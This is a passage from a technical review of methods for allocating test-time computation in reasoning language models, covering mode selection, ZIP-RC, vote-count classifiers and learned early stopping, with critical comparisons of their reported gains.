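These figures allow a comparison at equal average token use. Randomly sending 32% of the MATH-500 problems to the Long version and the rest to the Short version would also use 2,811 tokens on average. It would score about 75.1%, so matching the mode to the problem added about 3 points. A similar mixture of NoThink and Long on GSM8K would score about 76.4%, so the gain there was under 2 points. There was almost no gain on AIME, where nearly every problem needs long reasoning.

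The saving on GSM8K also came with lower accuracy, as the original model scored 83.1%, 5 points more than the version that chooses its mode. An earlier attempt with two modes failed on a version of CountDown, the arithmetic puzzle described above. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and using more tokens did not make failed attempts succeed. Because longer reasoning never helped on this task, the model could not learn when to use it.

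### Predicting success during the answer

Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, trained models to predict, at every token, both how good the finished answer will be and how many tokens remain. Their method, ZIP-RC, reads these predictions from unused entries in the model's vocabulary, so they need no extra run of the network. A program uses them to decide which unfinished samples to continue, which to drop and whether to start new ones. For a set of samples *A*, it maximises

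$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{s\in A} Z_s\Big] - \beta\left(\alpha\sum_{s\in A}\mathbb{E}[L_s] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{s\in A} L_s\Big]\right),$$

where *Z* is the predicted quality of a sample and *L* its remaining length. The sum measures total computation, and the last term measures waiting time, since parallel samples take as long as the longest one. The weight β sets the overall price of cost, and α divides it between computation and time.

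The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024. Cost is relative to a single sample and weights computation at 10% and waiting time at 90%.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, three samples | 53.1% | 1.40 |
| Three samples, weighted by the model's learned self-evaluation | 59.4% | 1.40 |
| ZIP-RC, up to eight samples | 65.8% | 1.43 |
| Dropping samples with low predicted quality | 43.3% | 1.33 |

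Learned scoring without adaptive allocation accounts for about half of ZIP-RC's lead over voting. Better allocation probably explains much of the rest, but methods with equal cost here can use different amounts of computation. Voting used three samples' worth, and its cost of 1.40 implies a waiting time of about 1.22. If ZIP-RC's waiting time was 1.0, it could have used 5.3 samples' worth for a cost of 1.43. Manvi and colleagues report that ZIP-RC also outperforms voting when only computation is counted. The last row shows that predictions can make results worse when the rule for using them is poor.

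ZIP-RC's training keeps the model's token probabilities close to their original values, so the reasoning steps are almost unchanged. Its advantage therefore comes from scoring and managing samples.

### Setting the number of votes in advance

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, leave the decision to a small separate classifier. It looks at features such as a question's length and the model's uncertainty in one quick run, then orders 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 votes. To train it, they measured accuracy at each number of votes and found the choice that maximises

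$$\text{Acc}(x,b) - \lambda\,C(b),$$

where *b* is the number of votes on question *x*, *C* their cost and λ a price that keeps average spending within the budget. As in Bae's analysis, the best allocation favours questions of intermediate difficulty.

With DeepSeek-V3 on MATH problems and a budget of three votes per question, the classifier's allocation scored 57.5% using an average of 2.73 votes per question. The paper highlights a 5.8-point lead over a fixed number of votes, but that baseline used only two per question. The lead was 4.1 points over a random allocation, which scored 53.4% with an average of 2.98 votes.

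Even this figure may be too high, because the evaluation probably included questions the classifier was trained on. Zhai and colleagues set aside 40 of their 200 questions for testing. Scores on so few questions should vary by several points from one random split to another, but the reported variation is about a tenth of a point.

### Learned stopping against fixed limits

Other researchers train a model to end a single chain of thought at the right moment. *Settle* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B reached 94.7% accuracy after such training, using 2,904 tokens on average. The original model with a uniform token cap reached 80.8% with 2,314. The trained model used about a quarter more tokens, so the 14-point gap doesn't measure the effect of better stopping alone.

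A stronger test compares learned stopping with the best fixed limit, chosen beforehand on separate data. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) did this for models that carry out tasks such as online shopping, and learned stopping had the higher success rate in most comparisons. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) found that learned stopping clearly outperformed a fixed limit for Qwen3 models on mathematics. For two R1-distilled models on GSM8K, however, which method did better depended on how the researchers defined the answer that full reasoning would have given. These models reasoned for fewer than 200 tokens before starting their final response, so there was little reasoning to cut.

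*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a November audit, found no existing method that was best across all models and tasks. For all five models tested, an ideal stopping rule would have been more accurate than full reasoning and used less computation. This rule uses the correct answer to decide when to stop, so it can stop on a lucky guess that no real rule would detect. Its results are therefore an upper bound on the improvement from early stopping, much as pass@k is for sampling.

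The main experiments on mode selection, ZIP-RC and the vote classifier do not include a comparison with adaptive self-consistency, a simple stopping rule from 2023. They show that using information about a problem to allocate computation works better than fixed or random allocation at a similar average amount of computation, but not that a learned policy uses that information better than the 2023 rule.

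### Dividing effort and choosing steps

The exam results are evidence against the idea that reasoning models have a general skill at managing computation. But they provide little evidence about how well a model manages computation within a question. A student who works through an exam in order and runs out of time may still choose each line of a proof well.

Earlier experiments also separate reasoning well from deciding how much to compute. Reinforcement learning improved the *Reasoning Cache* loop without changing its fixed number of rounds. ZIP-RC improved how computation was divided but left the reasoning steps nearly unchanged. Kassenaar and colleagues' model likewise learned to use less computation on easy problems without becoming more accurate overall.

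A model that divides its effort poorly among questions may therefore still choose its steps well within one. Poor division does narrow the agency explanation, though. Any advantage that today's reasoning models get from learned control is more likely to come from how they work on a single problem than from how they divide tokens among several.
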